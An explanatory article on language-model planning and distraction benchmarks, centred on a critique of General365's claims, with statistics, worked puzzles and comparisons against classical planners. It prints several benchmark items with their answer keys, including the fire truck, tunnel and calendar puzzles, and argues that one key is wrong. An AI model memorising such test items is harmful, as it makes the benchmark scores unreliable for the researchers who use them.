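# Strategic planning and distraction in language models: what reasoning benchmarks show

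## What planning and distraction tests measure

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one piece at a time. Researchers test these programs with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Planning tests require a model to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and sometimes to find the most efficient one. Distraction tests add misleading or irrelevant material to the input and measure how many more answers the model gets wrong.

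*General365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday reasoning, names strategic planning and handling distractions as the main weak points of the models tested. The finding doesn't settle whether these weaknesses are real or result from task design, whether current models still have them, or whether they share a cause.

### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text, and then the computation runs again. The prompt and the model's own output enter this computation in the same way, as earlier tokens.

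The mechanism that connects tokens to each other is called attention. In the transformer, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced, each position in the output can draw on every position up to and including itself. The model gives each available token a compatibility score e and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(e_j) / (sum of exp(e_k) over all available tokens k)

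The attention weights are all above zero and add up to one, so an extra token always takes some weight away from the tokens already there. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) restates this result from earlier work. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points above all the others. It receives about 60% of the weight among 100 irrelevant tokens, and about 13% among 1,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that the relevant token's lead must grow with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant tokens for it to keep its share. More text also raises the odds that some irrelevant token scores high by chance.

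This arithmetic explains how a stray sentence can affect the answer, but not how much harm it will do, since a model contains many attention units and training can push the scores of useless tokens very low. Some recent models work differently. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small module scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention step uses only the top-ranked ones. Any earlier token can still be selected, but most of a long text may get no weight at a given step.

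A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and the units of text in that working are called reasoning tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one way to train such a model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained an early version, R1-Zero, on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct final answers in the right format without constraining the content of the working. During training, the model's working grew longer, and it began to check earlier steps and try other approaches. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

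Writing out its working clearly helps a model plan, because it can draft a route, find the fault in it and start again. The benefit is less clear for distraction. The model may use the working to discard an irrelevant fact, but copying that fact into the working also repeats it in the text the model can draw on for its answer.

### A small delivery task

A van and a parcel are at a depot, and the parcel has to reach a customer. All the roads are one-way. From the depot, the van can go to Ashby for €1 or to Brook for €3. The road from Ashby to the customer costs €9, and the road from Brook costs €2. Loading and unloading are free.

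The state is where the van and the parcel are at a given moment. An action changes the state and has preconditions. For example, the driver can load the parcel only when the van and the parcel are in the same place. The goal is a condition on the final state, here that the parcel is with the customer. A valid plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, with each action's preconditions met. Loading, driving through Ashby and unloading is a valid plan that costs €10. Going through Brook instead costs €5, and this is the optimal plan because no valid plan is cheaper.

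A driver who looks only at the next road will pick Ashby, because €1 is less than €3, and will then have to pay the €9. This choice is greedy because it takes the action that looks best now without estimating what it leads to later. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that a greedy rule can end up arbitrarily far from the best plan. In this example, the gap would be much larger if the €9 road cost €900. One step of lookahead is enough to find Brook, and the paper also proves that such lookahead gives strictly better worst-case guarantees. These proofs are about the rule, so finding out whether a particular language model follows it requires examining the model's actual choices.

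Planning is finding the route, and execution is carrying out a known procedure step by step without error. The distinction hardly matters with one parcel, but with 300 parcels a model may have a perfect method and still make a mistake on the 212th. A score that records only failure does not show whether the planning or the execution went wrong. The number of dependent steps in a task is its horizon. Researchers also use the word for the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes the evaluator METR's 50% horizon as the task duration at which success on a single try falls to half.

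### Checking a plan and counting its cost

Planning researchers write tasks like this one in a formal notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file defines the possible actions and their preconditions, and another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A program called a validator can then check any proposed plan. According to *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), the standard validator, VAL, tests whether each action's preconditions hold when that action is reached and whether the final state satisfies the goal. For an invalid plan, it identifies the first action whose preconditions fail. If a model proposed driving to Brook, driving to the customer and unloading, VAL would flag the unloading because the parcel isn't in the van.

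*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) argues for using a validator to check plans against a formal description of the task. The usual evidence that a system can plan is an overall success rate, another model's verdict or a persuasive explanation, but none of these tests whether it can plan. An explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. However, somebody must first write the formal description, and the validator will miss whatever the description leaves out.

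Validity does not settle whether a plan is a good one. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, accept any valid plan, a standard that the field calls satisficing. To measure excess cost, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, first run VAL and then compute

optimality gap = (cost of the plan − optimal cost) / optimal cost

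For the delivery through Ashby, the gap is (10 − 5) / 5, or 100%. Calculating the gap requires a known optimum. Bohnet and colleagues derive theirs from a formula, while other studies use a conventional search program.

The same model can score very differently on the two standards. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a set of travel-planning tasks in which every tool has a price. GPT-4o returned the correct answer in 90% of the shorter tasks but followed the cheapest sequence of tool calls in only 14%.

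### Changing one sentence of an arithmetic problem

A distractor is material in the input that is irrelevant to the answer but can change the model's output. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem in which Elsa has five apples, Anna has two more than Elsa, and the model must find their total, which is 12. The paper's distractor is a sentence about Liz's peaches. The other two additions below were made up for comparison.

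| Added sentence | What it is | Correct answer | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liz has four peaches. | Irrelevant text | 12 | 16 |
| Last week Anna had three more apples than Elsa. | Hard negative | 12 | 13 |
| In this problem, "more" means "fewer". | Rule against habit | 8 | 12 |

A hard negative is a distractor that closely resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. The sentence about last week has the right people, the right fruit and a usable number, so it gives a model fewer clues that it is irrelevant than the peaches do.

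The model has to use the redefinition of "more" and suppress the word's ordinary meaning, so the redefinition is not a distractor. Errors of this sort are semantic interference, in which the usual meaning of words or a familiar association conflicts with the task's stated rules. Ignoring a distracting sentence is different from following a strange one, and a model could be good at only one of them. Liu and colleagues' "Semantic Interference" category includes both, since it covers misleading information as well as rules that defy common sense.

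### What a score is evidence for

Most benchmarks use an answer key instead of a validator, and the score is the percentage of final answers that match the key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81% used exact matching of answers, but only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Their main concern is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. They trace how a claim about an ability depends on the task that stands in for it and the rule used to score that task. GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning and is scored by exact match. The claim is less well supported when the task also requires something that nobody measures. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require a particular output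 format, which can itself be hard for a model. A model that found the route through Brook but wrote it in the wrong notation would score zero for planning.

A low score in one category is a reason to look for a weakness, but it cannot show what caused the failures. In General365, the "Optimal Strategy" problems require choosing the most efficient of several workable courses of action. They are different problems from those in most other categories, and they may also be longer or need more arithmetic. Nearly 70% of the benchmark's problems have two or more category labels, so a failure counted against strategy may have come from complicated constraints in the same question.

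A paired design separates the effect of a distraction from the difficulty of the problem by giving the same model two versions of each question that differ in only one way. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 word problems, but only 70 when an irrelevant sentence about peaches is added to each. The arithmetic is the same in both versions, so the drop must come from the added sentence or from random sampling, and repeated runs give an estimate of the variation due to sampling. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) expresses such results as the ratio of disturbed accuracy to baseline accuracy, here 0.78.

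Pairing also makes the measurement more precise. A question that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the other, so subtracting the results question by question cancels the shared difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for comparing two models, and the same logic applies to one model on two versions of a task. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), controlled experiments that combine pairing with averaging over repeated answers can detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could.

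Shi and colleagues took 100 easy problems, each of which at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and generated 58,052 variants, each with one irrelevant sentence added. They checked by hand that the additions left the answers unchanged. With basic prompts, the models solved every variant of no more than 18% of the problems they had solved without the added sentence. The models were OpenAI systems from 2022, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the design is still used. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) refined it by generating arithmetic problems from a graph of dependencies to control exactly where the distractors went.

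Adding a distracting sentence makes the input longer as well as more confusing. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, address this by running each question in four conditions: clean, with a random document, with a random old chat, and with a hard negative. If the hard negative hurts performance more than the random document does, extra text alone is unlikely to be the reason. They had a language model write the hard negatives, then filtered out 2.7% of the data so that no distractor would help with the answer.

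Planning has its own paired test, obfuscation, which replaces the meaningful names in a task with random strings and leaves the logic unchanged. For example, "drive" becomes a jumble of letters but keeps the same preconditions and effects. Conventional planning programs do equally well on both versions because they don't use the meanings of the words. If a language model does worse on the obfuscated version, the renaming caused it. The comparison does not show whether the model relied on the meanings or had trouble keeping track of random strings.

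### One try and every try

Because token choice involves randomness, a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal ordinary accuracy. If a model succeeds in c of n recorded tries at a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c,k) / C(n,k), the share of all groups of k recorded tries that contain only successes. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

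Single-try accuracy hides a large difference in consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. Suppose two models each score 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so it still solves 50% of tasks on all 20 of 20 tries. The other has an even chance on every task, so its chance of solving a given task 20 times in a row is about one in a million. This difference matters for studying planning because the first model lacks an ability on certain tasks, while the second has the ability on every task but uses it unreliably. *Beyond pass@1* raises the same objection to the 50% horizon.

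Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single tries and solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 tries. If it had had the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them every time, so most of its failures must fall on particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B's success on a given task looks more random. It succeeded on 51.7% of single tries and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time.

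## General365: the benchmark that named the two weak points

General365 appeared in April 2026. Models were scoring very well in competition mathematics and physics, and Liu and colleagues built the benchmark to find out whether this skill carries over to everyday reasoning. The team works at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also trains language models. The benchmark has 365 original problems, called seeds, and 1,095 variants, three for each seed. None of the problems needs knowledge beyond school level, although some of the puzzles would be hard for most adults.

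General365 tested 26 models, using the highest reasoning effort for those with an adjustable setting. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answered 62.8% of the items correctly. Only one other model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 60%, the paper's pass mark.

### How the authors built the benchmark

General365 crowdsourced its seed problems. Each had to be original, impossible to find through an ordinary web search, and accompanied by a worked solution and an answer. Reviewers checked the problem, solution and answer against each other and gave each seed one or more of eight category labels. General365 then dropped problems that top models solved easily or that closely resembled those in existing benchmarks, and added handwritten problems to categories that had too few.

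A language model wrote ten variants of each seed, changing the story or the constraints but keeping the core reasoning. Human experts threw out the faulty variants and wrote replacements when a seed had fewer than three left. The final selection took difficulty and diversity into account.

To grade the 238 seeds with numerical answers, software extracts the model's final number and compares it with the answer key. For the other 127, which have multiple-choice or text answers, GPT-4.1 judges whether the response matches the key. The authors reviewed 1,460 of these gradings by hand and found that 99.6% were right. The grader therefore compares responses with the key reliably, but the key itself could still be wrong, which matters for one of the problems below.

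### The claim and the results table

Liu and colleagues name two weak points, Semantic Interference and Optimal Strategy. They write that accuracy in both is "consistently approximately 10% lower" than the models' overall average, and infer that current models struggle with long-term strategic planning and are easily misled by distracting information and "cognitive traps."

Their results table lists every model's accuracy in every category. It has no averages across models, but these are easy to calculate from the columns:

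| Category | What it asks for | Average of 26 models | Average of the ten best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive & Backtracking | Trying an idea, checking it and going back | 61.6% | 66.8% |
| Branching & Enumeration | Working through every case | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| Complex Constraints | Meeting many conditions at once | 55.0% | 61.4% |
| **All problems** | | **52.0%** | **58.7%** |
| Implicit Information | Finding an unstated rule from clues | 50.6% | 59.0% |
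| Probability & Uncertainty | Judging likelihood from partial information | 48.5% | 55.9% |
| Semantic Interference | Following odd rules or ignoring misleading facts | 47.3% | 51.6% |
| Optimal Strategy | Choosing the most efficient course of action | 41.9% | 48.5% |
| Spatial & Temporal | Tracking positions or times as they change | 41.8% | 51.4% |

The table supports the claim about Optimal Strategy. All 26 models scored lower in this category than overall, by an average of 10 points, and the average gap is the same for the ten best models. The gap ranges from 2.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 16.1 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

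The claim about Semantic Interference is too strong. On average, models score less than 5 points lower in this category than they do overall, though the gap is 7 points for the ten best models. Only four models have a gap of 9 points or more, and the largest is 11 points, for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-235B scored slightly higher in this category than overall.

The table also shows a third weak category, Spatial & Temporal, which is missing from the paper's conclusion. It has the lowest average, by a tenth of a point. It was the worst category for ten models, while Optimal Strategy was worst for twelve and Semantic Interference for three. Even among the ten best models, the Spatial & Temporal gap is about as large as the one for Semantic Interference. A reader who saw only the averages would probably name Optimal Strategy and Spatial & Temporal as the two weak points.

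One pattern supports General365's choice. The Semantic Interference gap is about 3 points among the 16 weaker models and 7 among the ten best, while the Spatial & Temporal gap shrinks from 12 points to 7. The stronger models therefore seem to have caught up somewhat on space and time while falling further behind on interference. Someone who cares mainly about the direction of progress could reasonably worry more about interference.

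### How few problems are behind a category

These comparisons rest on fewer problems than the benchmark's size suggests. Every Optimal Strategy score in the table matches a whole number out of 120 after rounding, such as 61 out of 120 for 50.8% and 27 out of 120 for 22.5%. Each seed has four versions including the original, so the category probably contains 30 seeds. The Semantic Interference scores fit 264 items in the same way, which would be 66 seeds. The same method gives 22 seeds for Probability & Uncertainty, the smallest category, which is consistent with the authors' figure of over 20.

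A gap of 10 points on 120 items is 12 items. All four versions of three seeds would be enough to produce it.

The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n independent items is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p close to one half, this gives about ±9 points for 120 items and ±6 for 264. But the four versions of a seed are not independent. They share their core reasoning by design, so a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others. If all four always succeeded or failed together, the benchmark would be equivalent to one with only 30 strategy problems and 66 interference problems, and the margins would double to about ±18 and ±12. The real margins are between these extremes. Such corrections can be larger elsewhere. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for evaluation statistics, cites a finding that accounting for repeated sampling of the same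 item can more than triple the standard error.

The seeds seem to differ from one another. Liu and colleagues paired each problem with its nearest neighbour and had Gemini 3 Pro rate how similar the reasoning was, from 0 to 5. The mean rating was 2.16, compared with 4.71 for BIG-Bench Hard, an older collection of reasoning tasks. This variety is a strength of the benchmark and makes it more reasonable to treat the 30 seeds as separate pieces of evidence.

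For a single model, the strategy gap may or may not be larger than chance would produce. Gemini 3 Pro's gap is 12 points, which exceeds the narrow margin but falls well inside the wide one. All 26 models show a gap, but this doesn't rule out chance, because they all answered the same questions. If three or four of the strategy problems happened to be unusually hard, every model would score lower on them, and testing more models would not correct for that.

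Averaging over models removes some of the noise, but how much depends on how widely the seeds differ in difficulty. If the share of models that solve a seed has a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, the margin of error on a 30-seed average would be about ±11 points, slightly more than the gap. For the 66 interference seeds it would be ±7, also more than the average gap in that category. Results for individual problems would settle the question, but the table reports only category totals.

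General365 does measure one source of variation, the randomness in a model's answers. Five models ran four times each, and each model's overall score stayed within 3 points. A rerun would probably give nearly the same overall scores, but a new set of 30 strategy problems might not give the same gap.

### Overlapping labels and the missing human score

Nearly 70% of the problems carry several labels, so one mistake about where people are standing can lower both the Optimal Strategy and Spatial & Temporal scores. These are the two lowest averages in the table, and they may be low partly because of the same problems.

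The natural remedy is to look only at problems with a single label, but if strategy problems have extra labels about as often as the rest, that would leave only about nine of the 30 seeds, which is too few to say much. A regression could instead estimate the effect of each label while holding the others fixed, but it would need results for individual problems, and with 30 strategy seeds its estimates would still be rough. Outside researchers could make a start with the 180 seeds that the authors have published along with their variants, 720 items in all. The authors keep the other half private to detect models that have seen the public questions in training.

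Liu and colleagues report no human score either. Without one, the 60% pass mark is arbitrary, and the gaps between categories are hard to interpret. People might also score 10 points lower on the strategy problems, in which case those problems are just harder. If the weakness were particular to language models, the gap would be larger for them than for people given the same time and information.

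### What removing easy problems does to the scores

General365 kept problems that strong models found difficult. This is a sensible way to make a benchmark that can still tell good models apart, but it means the scores are low partly because of how the problems were selected.

Removing solved problems can also create differences between categories. A model might solve 80 of 100 strategy problems and 80 of 100 seating puzzles. The builders then remove 75 of the solved strategy problems but only 60 of the solved seating puzzles, perhaps because they checked the strategy problems more strictly. The model now solves 5 of the 25 remaining strategy problems (20%) and 20 of the 40 remaining seating puzzles (50%), a 30-point gap between categories that were originally equally difficult.

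Nobody outside the project can tell whether something like this happened in General365, because the paper doesn't specify which models the team used as the filter, what counted as "easily solvable", or how many problems were removed from each category. The team also added problems by hand to small categories, and Optimal Strategy, with 30 seeds, is one of the smaller ones. It is also unclear whether those additions went through the same filter.

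Other benchmark builders have filtered tasks in a similar way and documented it better. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) built *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* to replace the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard after the best models had passed 90% on it. They chose two reference models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an early Gemini reasoning model, and kept making each task harder or replacing it until both models scored below 70%.

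In one case, this led Kazemi and colleagues to design a task around a particular model's method. The original task asked whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" were true. Making the expressions much longer had no effect, because the model was evaluating each one as a line of Python code. The final version uses ordinary sentences and bits of mathematics in the expressions, so a single line of code no longer solves it. They publish the threshold and the names of the reference models, so readers can see that the design required those two models to score low.

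The same reasoning applies to General365's headline comparison. The paper contrasts its best score of 62.8% with near-perfect results in mathematics and physics, and concludes that models' reasoning depends heavily on the domain. But the committees that write competition problems don't filter out the ones that language models can solve, so the contrast may come partly from General365's filter and partly from the domain. The scores can't separate the two effects.

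### A fire truck, nine tunnels and a strange calendar

The paper prints one example for each category, and working through them shows what the labels mean in practice. Each example is shown with only the category it illustrates, so it may have other labels too.

The Optimal Strategy example is about a fire truck that has to travel 10 km. The speed limit is 60 km/h, but the truck can average 80 km/h. The route has three sets of traffic lights, each with 58 seconds of red, 58 of green and 4 of yellow, and the truck is certain to meet at least one full red light. The task is to find the shortest possible time, "ignoring traffic congestion and any issues of legality".

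The answer in the key is 7.5 minutes, the time it takes to drive 10 km at 80 km/h. Since legality doesn't count, the truck can break the speed limit and drive through the red light. A model that assumes the truck waits for one full red light gets 8 minutes and 28 seconds, and one that also assumes the truck keeps to the speed limit gets 10 minutes and 58 seconds.

The problem involves only a very small choice. Once the model understands what "legality" covers, it only has to do a single division. It does not have to compare long sequences of actions or give up something now for a better result later. Most of the text is numbers that the model should ignore, so the problem would fit the description of Semantic Interference at least as well as that of Optimal Strategy. A model that failed it would have been distracted or would have read the instruction too narrowly, but the failure would still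 lower its Optimal Strategy score.

A problem that clearly requires an optimal strategy appears under a different heading. In it, a wounded soldier is hiding in one of nine tunnels in a row. You can check one tunnel at a time, and between checks he moves to a tunnel next to the one he was in. How many checks do you need to be certain of catching him?

The answer is 14, and one way to do it is to check the tunnels in this order:

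2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2

The soldier moves by one tunnel each time, so his tunnel number alternates between even and odd, as does the number of the tunnel you check during the first sweep. If he starts in an even tunnel, the two numbers are always both even or both odd during that sweep, so he is an even number of tunnels away. He can't slip past, because when he is two tunnels ahead and moves towards you, he arrives where you check next. If the first sweep fails, he must have started in an odd tunnel. Checking tunnel 8 twice makes the two numbers both even or both odd from then on, so the sweep back catches him.

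No plan with fewer than 14 checks works, because each of the seven tunnels from 2 to 8 needs one check on an odd turn and one on an even turn. If you never check tunnel 5 on an even turn, for example, the soldier can be there on every even turn and step into tunnel 4 or 6 on each odd turn, whichever you are not checking, so you never catch him.

This is planning in the full sense, since the solver has to find the shortest sequence of actions guaranteed to reach a goal. In *Finding a Princess in a Palace*, Britnell and Wildon (2012) studied it as an optimal-search problem in which a prince looks for a princess who changes rooms every night. They proved that searching a row of m rooms takes 2m − 4 days when m is at least 3. General365 uses the puzzle to illustrate Recursive & Backtracking, the category in which models do best, though their results on this particular puzzle are unknown. But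 if the highest-scoring category includes problems like this one and one of the lowest includes the fire truck problem, the difference between the two categories' scores is a poor measure of planning ability.

The puzzle also fits badly with the rule that seeds must be original and impossible to find by searching the web. A puzzle page, *Yoak* (2009), has the same problem with a fox and five holes, and within days a reader offered a solution in six checks, the same number the formula gives. In September 2026, *Fox and the Foxholes* (ChatGPT, 2026) presented a solution for any number of holes, credited to a language model that it identifies as GPT-6 Astra Pro. The solution contains a correct plan and the argument about odd and even turns used above. It is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar search problem, because a proof had already been in print for 14 years.

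The Semantic Interference example is a calendar puzzle set in a parallel universe. It involves a tribe whose months originally had the "opposite" lengths to ours, except for February, so a month with 31 days in our calendar had 30 in theirs, and vice versa. In 2070 everyone adopts a policy that adds a day to odd-numbered months and takes a day from even-numbered ones. This policy applies to all calendars "at any time before and after this moment". In 2130 another event swaps leap years with common years and makes the tribe's calendar the same as ours. The task is to find 10a + b, where a is the number of days in March 2000 and b is the number in February 2105.

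Both dates are before 2130, so the last event is irrelevant. March has 31 days in our calendar and therefore had 30 in the tribe's. It is an odd-numbered month, and the policy covers earlier dates, so it gains a day and *a* = 31. 2105 is not a leap year, so February has 28 days and loses one, giving *b* = 27. The result is 310 + 27 = 337.

The key gives 327, which is the answer if the 2070 policy does not apply to the year 2000 and March 2000 keeps its 30 days. But the question states that the policy does reach back to 2000. The grader would therefore reject 337 from a model that followed the strange rule as written, and accept 327 from one that fell back on the ordinary assumption that policies don't change the past. This is the opposite of what the category is meant to reward, which Liu and colleagues define as suppressing habits and following the given rules.

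One faulty key would not matter much by itself. If all four versions of the seed shared the mistake, it would affect 4 of 264 items, or 1.5 points. But the mistake is concerning because it appears in one of only a handful of printed examples, and another of them has a smaller flaw. In the Implicit Information example, the solver has to replace countries with numbers, so that "Australia ^ Brazil" is 7776 and "India − Canada" is 5. Ranking countries by total area correctly gives 6⁵ and 7 − 2, and it also gives the answer in the key. Yet the question says that somebody tried ranking by total area and failed. Several of the other keys are correct. For example, a puzzle about distributing eight cartons of milk among eight boxes has exactly the 16 solutions that the key gives. The printed examples are too few to estimate how many keys are wrong.

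### What follows for planning and distraction

The inference about "long-term strategic planning" goes beyond the definition of Optimal Strategy, which doesn't require the courses of action to be long. The authors report output length only for the benchmark as a whole (over 13,000 tokens per problem for Gemini 3 Pro), and they don't count the steps in a solution. Longer solutions could therefore explain the low scores without any special difficulty in choosing between plans.

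The score also doesn't distinguish a plan that works but is too slow from a misread question or an addition error in the best plan's total. A program can tell such errors apart on planning-competition tasks, where recent models have found valid and sometimes shortest plans.

General365 doesn't measure how much distraction hurts performance, because it has no pairs of problems that differ only in whether the misleading part is included. Its variants change a seed problem's story or constraints instead. A model might fail the calendar puzzle because of its habits, because it can't keep track of four rules at once, or because the answer key is wrong, and the score would be the same in each case.

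Comparing models with and without long working gives a more useful hint. The table includes three families in both forms. The change in accuracy from the chat model to the reasoning model, in points, is as follows:

| Family | All problems | Optimal Strategy | Semantic Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +17.3 | +25.8 | +12.1 |
| LongCat-Flash | +9.1 | +11.7 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | +8.7 | +7.5 | −1.5 |

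With long reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved most on Optimal Strategy and least on Semantic Interference, out of eight categories. Semantic Interference also improved least in the Qwen pair and second least in the LongCat pair. Long reasoning seems to help much more with strategy, at least in two of the three families, whereas one would expect similar gains if both weak points came from the same fault. The difference fits the idea that a model can use its reasoning to draft and compare plans but may carry a misleading assumption through all of it.

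This is weak evidence. The two models in a pair can differ in their training as well as in how long they think, and the Qwen decline is only four items out of 264. But both models in each pair answered the same questions, so chance in the choice of problems matters less here than it does for the gaps between categories.

### Scores for newer models

The newest models in the table date from early 2026, and the selection is uneven, with only one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 48.6%. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues' project page still listed the original 26 models, and as of December 2026 there seem to be no published General365 scores for any newer model.

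Even Meituan appears to have moved on to other tests. The model card for its later model, *LongCat-2.0*, reports results on coding, web research, mathematics and science but not on General365. In November 2026, Meituan launched the successor, LongCat-2.5, with results on nine benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *美团发布新一代大模型LongCat-2.5* (2026), a report on the launch by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, does not name General365 among them.

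The only evidence about the direction of change therefore comes from comparing successive models in the original table. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, overall accuracy rose by 14.1 points. Accuracy on Optimal Strategy rose by 16.6 points, from 34.2% to 50.8%, while accuracy on Semantic Interference rose by only 7.6 points, from 48.1% to 55.7%. After another year of progress, the accuracy figures are very probably out of date, but nobody has published results showing whether either gap has closed.

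## Planning competition tasks: valid plans and shortest plans

Much of the early evidence that language models cannot plan came from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand moves one block at a time to turn one set of towers into another. In 2023, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues released PlanBench, a benchmark that includes such tasks. Its Mystery Blocksworld version keeps the rules but replaces the familiar names. According to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, models wrote plausible plans that failed validation, especially after the renaming. Asking a model to criticise its own plans made the plans worse, while using a reliable outside checker improved them. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves and should only propose plans for such a checker to test. Early reasoning models did much better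 but were still unreliable on larger and renamed tasks.

The usual PlanBench Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, so failing them is more informative than passing them. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without tools, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. Another language model graded each plan against a reference solution, and it may have rejected valid plans that took a different route. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the tasks into PDDL for a classical planner to solve, its score rose to 100%, so it could write the rules down correctly even though it mostly failed to plan with them itself.

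### Models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues tested models on much larger tasks. They took eight domains, or sets of rules, from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some tasks need plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The validator VAL checked its plan. The three classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

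Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, and the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use as a baseline. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so most of the progress in OpenAI's models came with the move to long reasoning.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | What the plan has to do | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
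|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange towers of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint a floor in a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |
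| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| **All 360 tasks** | | **234** | **245** | **231** |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is small, and another set of eight domains could easily have put the planner first. Gemini is 36 tasks ahead in Childsnack and Spanner combined and 25 behind in the other six. In Rovers it solves about half as many tasks as the planner.

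Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Childsnack, a model that has worked out how to serve one child can do much the same for the next 200. A general-purpose planner doesn't start with that shortcut and has to search through combinations of actions. In Rovers, by contrast, several vehicles share the work, so one choice can interfere with another in more ways.

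These results are still strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot plan. They are also evidence against General365's broad inference about long-term planning, at least when any valid plan is acceptable. The models produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 found in Miconic.

The comparison does not adjust for computing resources. The planners run on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finish in seconds. DeepSeek-R1, another of the models tested, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. A classical planner also returns only valid plans, whereas somebody has to check a language model's plan before using it.

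### Taking the meaning out of the names

Corrêa and colleagues also gave the models obfuscated versions of all 360 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 solved tasks to 231, a drop of 6%. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 (26%), DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93 (41%), and GPT-4.1 from 20 to 0.

Models therefore do depend on familiar names, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, depended on them much less. However, it used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

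Differences within a single domain are less reliable than these totals. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41 Spanner tasks instead of 31. These gains are probably due to chance, since removing information shouldn't help and each model attempted each task only once.

A model might also do well on the obfuscated tasks because it recognises the puzzle behind them. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning for signs of this. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example by noticing that the rules involved pushing things around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

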